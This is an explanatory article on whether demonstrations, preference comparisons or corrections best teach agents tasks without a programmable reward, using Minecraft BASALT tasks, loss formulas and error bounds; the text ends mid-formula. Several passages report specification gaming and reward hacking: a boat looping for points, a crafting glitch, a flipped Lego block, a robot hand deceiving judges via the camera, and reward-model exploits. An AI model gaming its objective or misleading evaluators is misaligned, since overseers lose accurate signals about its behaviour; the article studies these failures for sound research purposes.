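# Demonstrations, preferences and corrections: how well each teaches an agent a task that has no programmable reward

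## Tasks that people can judge but programs cannot score

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, sometimes through a robot's body. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is now nearly always a neural network. A rollout, called a "trajectory" in many papers, is a recording of one attempt at a task, from the first observation to the last. For an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, each observation is a frame of the screen and each action is some combination of key presses and mouse movement. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so a five-minute rollout contains 6,000 observation-action pairs.

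Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward over the whole attempt. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which gains reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The method needs many attempts. The Minecraft experiments in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (OpenAI, 2022) used about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or more than 26 years of play. Training on that scale is possible only with a programmable reward, a score that a program can compute without anyone watching.

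Many tasks have no score that a program can compute. A person can see whether a folded shirt is neat, or whether a new house suits the village around it, without knowing how to write a program that makes the same judgment. People can instead teach the agent by showing it how to do the task, telling it which of its attempts was better, or stepping in when it goes wrong. These methods give the agent different information and take different amounts of effort, and it isn't obvious in advance which is the best use of a teacher's next hour.

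### How a hand-written reward goes wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the best-known warning against writing a reward for a task that programs cannot score. The company had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's own score as the reward. Players understand that the point is to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over each time they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

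*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the common name to behaviour in which an agent meets its literal objective but misses the intended outcome. Its list already had around 60 examples.

In one of the newer cases, researchers on the VPT project wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe. This takes a long chain of simpler items, so they rewarded each item along the way: an eighth of a point per log, one point for a crafting table, and eight for the diamond pickaxe. According to Dharna and colleagues, Minecraft has a glitch that makes an item appear in the inventory without being crafted if a player clicks it in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment. The player can't use the item, but the reward program counted it. The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table this way, and without a real table it could not make even a wooden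 pickaxe.

It is unclear how much damage the glitch did. In Dharna and colleagues' account, the agent stalled before making its first pickaxe, but *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that an agent from the same broad starting model got as far as furnaces and iron ore. An agent with extra training on videos of people's first few minutes of play avoided the problem entirely. The researchers guess that it had already seen enough proper crafting, in which case human examples steered it past a bad reward.

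The two failures had different causes. CoastRunners worked as its makers intended, but the score was a poor stand-in for winning. Rewarding a crafting table was reasonable, and a bug broke the link between the reward and the table. In both cases the designer had failed to foresee something. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, trace the problem to reinforcement learning treating a reward as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation that could arise, when it is really one piece of possibly flawed evidence about what the designer wanted. Better algorithms don't help here because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a stronger learner is more likely to find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

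A person watching the boat would have spotted the problem within a minute. OpenAI suggested as much, and its proposed remedies included demonstrations, human evaluation of the agent's attempts, and sharing control with the agent.

### The waterfall

Shah and colleagues introduced BASALT, a set of four Minecraft tasks chosen because a reward for them looked hard to write. In one of them, MakeWaterfall, the agent starts among steep hills with two buckets of water and some tools for getting around. It must create a waterfall and then take a scenic photograph of it, and people judge the result. Minecraft has no camera, so in the 2021 version the agent threw a snowball to mark the moment of the photograph. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the later version, in which the agent ends the episode and its final view is the photograph.

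A program that replaced the human judges would have to work from pixels alone, because the rules bar contestants from reading the game's internal state, on the grounds that the real world offers no such thing. The program must recognise falling water at any distance and in any light. It must also establish that the agent made the waterfall, because the hills have natural ones too. A single frame doesn't settle that, as AIcrowd, which hosted the 2021 contest, notes in explaining why agents without memory struggle with the task. The program therefore has to follow the whole rollout and connect the agent emptying a bucket to water seen later from another angle. Finally, it must check that the agent's waterfall is in the last frame.

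With enough work, a good engineer could probably program most of that. Scoring whether the picture is "scenic" is harder. If the program rewards the share of the final frame that falling water fills, the best policy is to stand with the camera pressed against the water. If it also requires a distance of at least ten blocks, the agent can still photograph the waterfall from the bottom of a ditch. Each new rule excludes one kind of bad picture, and the programmer has to think of every kind before the agent finds it.

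The form that BASALT's judges filled in also combines questions of fact with questions of judgment. Two factual questions ask whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. Others ask which player chose the better location and which took the better picture. Milani and colleagues report that one team's agent made waterfalls at close to the human rate but did poorly on location and picture.

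Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that there might be no true reward to approximate when people judge by taste, and perhaps inconsistently. The best an agent can do then is produce what its judges tend to prefer.

### What the teacher does

A **demonstration** is a recording of a person doing the task. BASALT's organisers paid experienced players to build "a beautiful waterfall" within five minutes and then position themselves for a picture. The recording captures the screen image and every key press and mouse movement, 20 times a second. The teacher must be able to perform the task through the agent's own controls, which is easy enough with a keyboard but much harder with a pair of robot arms. The recording doesn't mark which moments mattered. Most of a waterfall demonstration is walking through hills, and only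 a tiny fraction is making the waterfall.

A **preference comparison** requires less of the teacher, who watches two rollouts, or short clips of them, and picks the better one. The two videos and the choice are recorded. Somebody who has never built anything in Minecraft can still judge which of two videos shows the better waterfall. But the choice applies to the whole video and doesn't show the agent what it should have done instead in the losing attempt. Judges also see only what the camera shows. In one early experiment with a simulated robot hand, the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the human judges as if the hand were grasping the object.

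For a **correction**, the teacher watches the agent, takes over the controls when it goes wrong, and hands them back once the trouble is past. The record includes the teacher's actions, the accompanying observations, and the moment of the takeover, which is a hint that the agent made a mistake just before it. This is the most demanding of the three jobs because the teacher has to judge well, act in time, and then perform from wherever the agent has ended up, which may be a difficult position.

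Researchers use "correction" for at least two other things, one of which is a physical push. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup high above a table and its owner presses the arm down. The robot should infer that the owner wants cups carried lower and do this from then on, even where nobody pushes, rather than copy the force of the hand. The owner must be able to reach the arm while it moves but needs no skill at operating it.

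The other is an edit to a finished rollout. AIcrowd describes this version for the waterfall task: people look through the agent's attempt, find a spot where it could have poured out its bucket, and tell it that it should have done so there, so nobody has to react in time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a pair (ξ, Δξ), where ξ is the agent's rollout, Δξ is the change, and ξ + Δξ is the improved rollout. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a correction means that a corrected rollout deserves at least as much reward as the agent's own from the same starting state. Under that definition, a correction is a comparison in which the teacher supplies one of the two rollouts. This differs greatly from taking over the controls, so a theorem about edits need not hold for takeovers. Here "correction" means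 a takeover unless the text specifies a push or an edit.

### Checkable success, uncheckable quality

Some tasks that need human teaching are easier to define than a scenic view, and the BASALT tasks vary in this respect. In one, the agent must pen up two animals of the same kind next to a village house, and a judge can check most of the requirements against a list. In another, the agent must build a house in the style of the village, and the judge must say on the form which house looks better.

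Success in many robot experiments can be judged almost by checklist. For example, a sensor or a quick look can show whether a plug is in its socket. It is harder to score how smoothly the arm moved or whether it scraped the casing on the way. Even a checkable goal is easy to misstate. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. A sound specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one.

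When a program can check success, an experimenter can count successes without hiring judges and can compare human teaching with reinforcement learning on the success signal alone. Results from such tasks show how well a form of human teaching gets the agent to the goal, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can also teach taste.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The figures in Milani and colleagues show why it isn't fair to give one agent a hundred demonstrations and another a hundred comparisons and see which does better.

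| BASALT task | Average demonstration | Average judged comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a cave | 60 s | 300 s |
| Make a waterfall | 84 s | 296 s |
| Build an animal pen | 119 s | 320 s |
| Build a village house | 391 s | 375 s |

For the waterfall task, a hundred demonstrations take a little over two hours of play, while a hundred comparisons take more than eight hours of judging. For the house task, the two take about the same time. The judges also answered several detailed questions and wrote a justification, so simply choosing between two videos would be faster. A demonstration lasting 84 seconds yields some 1,700 observation-action pairs, though neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, while a comparison yields one choice. Counting labels can therefore rank demonstrations and comparisons in the opposite order from counting hours. Hours are usually the better measure because time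 is what the teacher gives up. The 2021 contest limited feedback during training by hours, with a cap of ten across all four tasks.

A person supervising a robot works for the whole rollout, including the long stretches where nothing goes wrong, so a study that counts only the seconds of takeover underestimates the human time that corrections take. Studies need to count robot time separately, because takeovers and comparisons both require the agent to run. On physical hardware, every rollout occupies a machine, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards.

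Comparisons and corrections usually begin from a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, because an untrained agent performs so badly that a judge can't tell which of its attempts is better and a supervisor has to intervene constantly. A fair test starts every method from the same policy and includes the time spent on those first demonstrations in the total. It should also include a control agent trained on additional demonstrations, collected in the same number of hours that the other methods spend on comparisons or corrections.

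In 2021, AIcrowd's contest page offered a guess about what each signal is good for: demonstrations for getting started, comparisons for general improvement, and corrections for fixing specific faults. Five kinds of evidence bear on this guess. Mathematical analysis can compare the signals with everything else held equal, but it assumes idealised teachers. Experiments can also use programs in place of human teachers, and these simulated teachers can produce thousands of labels of each type without tiring. Minecraft contests use human judges and open-ended tasks, but the competing teams differ in much more than the signal they used. Trials on physical robots compare corrections with further demonstrations, mostly on tasks where success can be checked. Studies of people as teachers measure the effort and error that the simulations leave out.

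## How an agent learns from each signal

For each frame of the game, a policy network outputs a probability for every action the agent could take. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the teacher's data. Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections lead to different losses. They also differ in who decides which frames are in the data, and this difference matters at least as much.

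### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning cuts the recordings into pairs, each with an observation o and the action a that the player took on seeing it, and trains the policy π to predict the action from the observation. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, state the goal as making the recorded actions as probable as possible on average, measured in logarithms. Over N pairs, the loss is then

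L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | o)

A pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave the player's action a probability of 90 percent, and 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. For robot arms, whose actions are continuous, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. Squared distance can favour a bad action halfway between two good ones. If half the players walk round a lake to the left and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is to walk straight into the water.

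The agent never has to act during this procedure, so a lab could train a cloned policy on a server without Minecraft installed.

The loss gives every step the same weight, which suits a task like walking much better than a task with one decisive moment. An average waterfall demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or about 1,680 steps. If the player empties the bucket once, the pour is 0.06 percent of the data. Suppose a policy has learned how often players pour but not when, so it gives pouring a probability of 1 in 1,680 at every step. Its loss at the step where the player did pour is 7.4, which adds only 0.0044 to the average over the whole demonstration. A policy that recognised the right ledge and gave pouring a 50 percent chance there would cut that to 0.0004, a reduction of 0.004. Raising the probability of the player's action from 50 to 51 percent on all the other steps would lower the average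 loss by 0.02, five times as much, without teaching the agent anything about making waterfalls.

The contest organisers' own cloned agent behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. Shah and colleagues report that it learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but usually didn't make one. They attribute this to the tiny share of pouring actions in the demonstrations.

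A right-click pours water from the bucket, but it also places blocks, and Milani and colleagues count 20 to 40 right-clicks in a typical waterfall demonstration. The policy has to distinguish the click that makes the waterfall from clicks that, for example, build steps up the hill. Ending the episode, which takes the photograph, is as rare as pouring. A policy that has learned only the average rate of this action, and samples actions from its own probabilities, will end its episodes after 84 seconds on average, whether or not a waterfall is in view. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it will never end the episode.

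More demonstrations supply more pours but leave these percentages unchanged. Milani and colleagues released a dataset of 4,176 waterfall episodes, which gives a large network thousands of pours to learn from, spread over seven million pairs. Their training code also discards the steps on which the player did nothing. If a third of the steps were idle, this would raise the share of pours from 0.06 to 0.09 percent. Weighting each pair's term in the loss is a stronger remedy, but someone then has to decide which steps are important.

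Cloning is also weak because its training data contains only situations that a competent player reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the training ignores how the policy's own actions change what it will observe next. If the agent bumps into a tree, for example, its screen fills with bark, a view that few demonstrators recorded. Its next action is close to a guess and may take it somewhere even less familiar. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.

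### Inferring a reward from the same recordings

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but uses them to search for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Roy (2024) describes the general procedure in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm guesses a reward and trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise it. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, changes the reward to reduce the difference, and repeats the process.

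On MakeWaterfall, an early guess at the reward might give points for altitude, since the players climb. An agent trained on that reward would climb a hill and stay there. Falling water appears in the demonstrations but not in the agent's rollouts, so the next version of the reward would give it a higher score. This may ease the rare-action problem, because pouring takes a single step but the water stays in view for many more.

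The basic method takes a lot of computation because each round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem. Newer versions save time by updating the policy only partially before adjusting the reward again. A harder problem is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Roy's extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. A more plausible candidate is a reward for having an empty bucket, since every successful demonstrator ended up with one, but an agent trained on that reward could tip its water into the nearest hole.

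Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The maximum-entropy rule makes the probability of a rollout τ proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ r(o, a))

Two rollouts with equal reward are then equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a rollout about 2.7 times as likely. The reward has to make the demonstrations probable compared with everything else the agent could have done, and the policy is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a definite way to fit a reward, but it can't determine whether to reward falling water or empty buckets if the two always occur together.

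Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is hard to outperform the demonstrators with inverse reinforcement learning, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a player who has five minutes may settle for a viewpoint that they would rate poorly as a judge.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

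Learning from preferences uses the same exponential, but weighs a clip against one alternative instead of against every possible rollout. The usual procedure comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A reward model gives every step a score, and the total R for a clip is the sum over its steps. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving a scale from pairwise choices, predicts the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

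P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose clip A shows the agent backing away from a new waterfall and clip B shows it crossing a meadow, and the reward model currently gives them totals of 2 and 1. The predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

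L = −log P(preferred clip ≻ other clip)

If the model gives clip A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.31 when the judge picks A and 1.31 when the judge picks B. Training raises the total predicted reward of the preferred clip and lowers that of the other, with a gradient equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected clip. If the judge picks A, that gradient is 0.27, but it would be only 0.05 if the model had given A a 95 percent chance, so pairs the model already predicts well have little effect.

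Comparisons can determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Total rewards of 102 and 101 give the first clip the same 73 percent chance of being preferred as totals of 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before training the agent on them. When a judge called two clips equally good, they set the target probability at 50 percent for each, and they discarded pairs that the judge couldn't compare. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Researchers still treat the basic formula and loss as standard, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) does.

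Each choice is between whole clips, so the reward model has to infer from many comparisons which frames influenced the choices. If clips with falling water are repeatedly chosen, the model gives higher scores to frames with falling water, but also to frames with anything else those clips share, such as a steep drop.

Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their hired judges took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Clips that short were enough for simulated robots and Atari games, but making a waterfall and photographing it takes longer than two seconds. One clip might show the agent pouring the water and another might show it taking the photograph, but neither would show that the agent had photographed its own waterfall. In Christiano and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the reward model learned more per clip from longer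 clips, but less per frame.

The complete procedure has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn a higher score from the reward model.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's rollouts, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

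The reward model scores every step without further human help, so people in these experiments judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. To learn more from each judgment, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Why the agent must already be fairly good

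Every clip in this procedure comes from the agent's own play. If none of the clips shows a waterfall, the judge can't prefer one that does, and the reward model gets no evidence that the agent should make one.

If one rollout in a hundred contains a waterfall, about 2 percent of random pairs will pair a rollout that has one with a rollout that doesn't. A judge would therefore have to compare about 50 pairs to give one useful answer on the central point of the task. BASALT's judges spent nearly five minutes on each comparison, so that answer would take about four hours. Once half the rollouts contain a waterfall, half the pairs are useful.

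Even with a perfect reward model, reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the agent has tried, so an agent that never empties its bucket is never rewarded for emptying it.

Human judges can help here by rewarding partial progress. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The people who judged clips of the game tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and Christiano and colleagues' agent did better with this feedback than an agent trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning on the real score. Similarly, a person judging the waterfall task could prefer climbing a hill to walking into a lake, and later prefer standing at a ledge with the bucket in hand. A simulated teacher that checked only for a finished waterfall would rate all of these equally.

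Demonstrations can also be used in the comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* pairs each demonstration with a rollout of random behaviour and records the demonstration as the winner. The reward model can then learn to score waterfalls highly before the agent has made any, but the agent still has to discover how to make one. Starting from a cloned policy that occasionally pours water gives the reward model waterfalls to learn from and the agent a way to make them.

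### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model is reliable, at best, on the kinds of clip that people have judged. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, including scenes that the model scores highly by mistake. For example, if the model gives high scores to pale vertical streaks because waterfalls have them, the agent may score well by standing among birch trunks instead of finding a waterfall.

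Christiano and colleagues saw an exploit of this kind in the table-tennis game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep judging new clips as the agent changes. In the birch forest, a judge would prefer almost any other clip to one of the agent staring at trees, so the next version of the reward model would give trees a lower score.

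A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving too far from where it started. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, give the version that developers use for language models:

maximise E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[R] is the average reward. The reference policy π₀ is the agent's policy before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. A high β keeps the agent close to the reference policy, including its faults. If β is low, the agent has more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

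Xiao and colleagues explain that cloning spreads probability over all the behaviour in the data, while the penalised objective concentrates it on behaviour with a high reward. If one demonstrator in ten photographs the waterfall from a ditch, an agent that clones the demonstrations accurately will do the same about one time in ten. Training on comparisons can make the agent do this less often if people prefer photographs taken from elsewhere.

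### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the penalised objective has a best solution that can be written down. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each rollout by exp(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same relation gives the reward for which a policy π would be the best solution:

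R(τ) = β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) + constant

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the constant cancel, because the formula depends only on the difference between two totals. With A as the preferred rollout and B as the other, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a difference in totals into a probability. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1. This gives the same 73 percent probability and loss of 0.31 as before.

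For a Minecraft rollout, the log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions. Training raises the probability of the actions in the winning rollout relative to those in the losing one. In effect, this is behavioral cloning with a bad example paired with each good one. The agent doesn't need to play again once the comparisons have been collected.

In this derivation, the constant cancels only if the two rollouts start from the same situation. This is easy to arrange in language, where both answers can respond to the same prompt, but harder in Minecraft. The clips that Christiano and colleagues compared generally started from different situations. In Minecraft, an experimenter could meet the condition by starting both attempts at the same spot in the same world. Even then, the basic method has no step in which the agent explores, so if nobody has recorded a waterfall,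 the agent won't learn to make one from the comparisons.

### Labelling the situations that the agent reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, tackles the cloned agent's trouble with unfamiliar views. The agent's own play now determines which situations get a label, and an expert supplies the right action for each. Ross and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows, with s for a situation and mᵢ for the expert's share of control in round i:

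```
D ← empty dataset
π₁ ← any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    play several rollouts; at each step the expert acts
        with probability mᵢ, and otherwise πᵢ acts
    for every situation s in those rollouts:
        ask the expert for the right action a
        add the pair (s, a) to D
    πᵢ₊₁ ← policy trained by behaviour cloning on all of D
return the policy that does best in validation
```

With m₁ = 1, the first round collects demonstrations. Ross and colleagues found that setting m to zero from the second round on often works best, so that the agent has full control and the expert only supplies labels.

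This can greatly increase the number of pours in the data. Suppose the cloned agent walks to a good ledge with the bucket and stands there for ten seconds. An expert would pour at any of those 200 steps. Since nobody carries out the expert's answer, the ledge stays dry, and all 200 steps get the label "pour". The agent had too few examples of pouring, and this one pause adds as many as 200 demonstrations would.

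The labelling is much harder for a person than for a program. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planning program as the expert for the game Super Mario Bros., and it could label every step. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that 30 seconds of robot movement at 20 steps a second would need 600 labels. A five-minute Minecraft rollout would need 6,000, and for each one a person would have to decide the exact keys and mouse movement for a single frame.

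In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that the labels would also be poor. People steer by watching what their last input did, and in DAgger the input often has no effect. If the expert and the agent alternate at random instead, the controls seem to lag, and people tend to overcorrect. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this caused the unstable learning they saw when they used DAgger to train a simulated car.

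### Letting the person take over

Their alternative, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, leaves the timing to the person. It replaces the middle of the loop with this:

```
    πᵢ acts until the person takes over
    the person acts until handing control back
    add to D only the pairs (s, a) from the person's steps
```

The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations, because an untrained agent would spend its time in situations that stop mattering once it can do the task. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The person has uninterrupted control during a takeover, so the labels should be as natural as those in a demonstration. Unlike a demonstration, they begin where the agent got into trouble. The algorithm also logs the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, measured as the disagreement among several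 copies of the network. It averages the last quarter of these values to estimate how much uncertainty is unsafe.

Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which the person can't recognise danger and react quickly. MakeWaterfall has a milder version of this difficulty. A driver has a clear reason to step in when a car drifts off the road, but an agent that walks past a good ledge has only missed an opportunity, and there may be another ledge nearby, so the supervisor has to decide how long to wait before intervening.

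In some systems, the robot decides when to ask for help. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, these robot-gated methods avoid labelling every state but depend on the accuracy of the robot's own estimates. For example, a policy that has learned to photograph natural waterfalls might have high confidence in its actions while doing the wrong task. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's actions with the policy's instead of switching control between them.

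### What a takeover leaves in the data

HG-DAgger stores the person's steps and discards the agent's. Mandlekar and colleagues object that this can make the next policy behave quite differently from the last, so that it gets into new kinds of trouble that no recorded correction covers. They keep the agent's steps as well. Training on these steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, which makes it more likely to reach the situations where the corrections apply.

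But keeping everything brings back the rare-action problem. Suppose an agent plays for 6,000 steps, and a supervisor controls it for 100 of them and empties the bucket once. The pour is then less than 0.02 percent of the data, a smaller share than in a demonstration. Mandlekar and colleagues' solution, Intervention Weighted Regression, draws half of every training batch from the supervisor's steps and half from the agent's. Each of the supervisor's 100 steps then counts 59 times as much as one of the agent's 5,900, and the pour rises to 0.5 percent of what the network trains on.

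Corrections get extra weight because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of actions works. In one of Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to put a pod into a coffee machine. Nearly any path across the table works, but a small error at the slot makes the pod hit the rim. People tend to take over near the slot, so the timing of their takeovers shows which steps are important, information that plain demonstrations lack.

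Liu and colleagues use the timing in the other direction too. Their system, Sirius, treats the steps just before a takeover as low-quality data and reduces their influence on training. The loss is a weighted form of behaviour cloning:

L = −(1/N) Σ w(o, a) log π(a | o)

The weight w is high for the person's corrections and low for the agent's steps just before them. The low weight makes sense for a gripper that is closing in the wrong place, but less sense for the agent that walked past the ledge, because it was walking well and its mistake was to keep going.

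The steps on which the person did nothing may also be informative. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, reason that a supervisor who leaves the robot alone must think that it is doing well enough. How much this reveals depends on how much trouble it is to take over. Their model has the form

P(takeover) = Φ(gap − c)

The gap is how much better the person's action would be than the one they expect from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If stepping in takes no effort (c = 0), the person takes over 84 percent of the time when the gap is 1 and half the time when it is 0. They are then about three times as likely to leave a good action (gap 0) alone as a bad one (gap 1). With c = 2, they leave the good action alone 98 percent of the time and the bad one 84 percent of the time, so not stepping in hardly distinguishes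 the two.

Supervisors generally have to decide whether to take over before they see the robot's next action, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train a second network to represent what the supervisor expects the robot to do. They train it together with the policy, using steps with and without takeovers. The formula usefully accounts for the supervisor's effort through c, but the researcher sets c, and the right value would be different for a tired or distracted supervisor than for an alert one.

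Giving corrections extra weight also assumes that they are right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when its progress stalled. The person's action had a higher long-run value than the robot's, according to a reference estimate, in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. Counting each corrected step 59 times would amplify the bad corrections along with the good. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance instead of as right answers.

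### The procedures side by side

The entries below describe the usual form of each procedure, with the main exceptions noted.

| | Demonstrations | Preference comparisons | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the situations in the data | The demonstrator | The agent, through its own rollouts | The agent until the takeover, then the person |
| Information in one label | The person's action at one step | Which of two clips is better as a whole | The person's action at one step, with the timing of the takeover as a hint that something had gone wrong |
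| Whether the agent must act during training | No for behaviour cloning; yes for inverse reinforcement learning | Yes, to produce clips and to practise on the reward model; direct preference optimisation needs only the clips | Yes, under a person's supervision |
| Typical failure | The agent misses rare but decisive actions, or drifts into situations that no demonstrator reached | The agent never produces the behaviour that judges would prefer, or exploits an error in the reward model | The person takes over late or acts badly, and the extra weight on corrections magnifies the error |

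## What mathematical analysis predicts

Mathematical analysis can compare signals while keeping the teacher and the task the same, which is hard to do in an experiment. But the results depend heavily on their assumptions, and two of the best-known results seem to contradict each other only because their assumptions differ.

### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step has a loss between 0 (all is well) and 1 (complete failure). A cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert visits. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper bound on the clone's extra loss that grows with the square of the task's length. As Ross and colleagues state it, the clone's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

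The policy stays on the expert's path until it first disagrees with the expert. Over T steps, it disagrees Tε times on that path on average, so the probability that it leaves the path is at most Tε. Its training data don't cover what happens after it leaves, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which totals at most T. Multiplying this probability by this cost gives εT².

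For example, let T be 400 steps, or 20 seconds of Minecraft, and let ε be 0.001, or one wrong action in a thousand. The chance of leaving the path is then up to 40 percent, and the bound is 160 failed steps. If errors are equally likely at every step, then when the policy leaves the path, it does so halfway through on average, and the same argument gives about 80 failed steps.

Errors do build up this badly in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a learner that predicts a sequence using its own last output as input. His formula applies to a learner that only has to keep repeating a 0 or a 1. One copying error flips the digit, and every later output is wrong until another error flips it back. With the numbers above, the learner gets about 62 outputs wrong on average, compared with 0.4 if it were given the correct previous digit each time.

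Most mistakes are less serious than that, because the agent can recover from them, as when it bumps into a tree and steps back. For DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the agent reaches, Ross and colleagues give an upper bound of uεT on the excess cost, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see why, suppose the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. At t = 0 the cost is the expert's, and at t = T it is the policy's. Increasing t by one gives the policy one more step, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. The T increases add up to at most uεT.

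In the example, the bound is now 0.4u. If the expert can always recover from a wrong action with a loss of five steps, u is 5 and the bound is 2. If some action ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as 400 and the bound is again 160. MakeWaterfall allows mistakes of both kinds. A wrong turn in a meadow wastes a few seconds, but ending the episode before there is a waterfall can't be undone. The advantage of corrections should therefore be largest where mistakes are common but reversible.

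However, comparing 160 with 0.4u overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is a different error rate in each bound. For cloning, it is the error rate in the expert's situations, while for DAgger it is the rate in the situations that the learned policy reaches, which are more varied and probably harder. If DAgger's rate were ten times higher, its bound would be 4u, which is lower than 160 only if u is below 40. The theorem also assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly as uT, and it guarantees only that at least one of the resulting policies is good.

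The DAgger bound applies to takeovers only if supervisors correct the policy's costly mistakes. The bound assumes the expert's action is available in every situation the policy reaches, but a supervisor provides actions only after stepping in. If the supervisor misses or tolerates a costly mistake, the data contain no correction for it.

### When cloning avoids the square

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that researchers have overestimated the gap between cloning and DAgger. They analyse cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ

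loss in total reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

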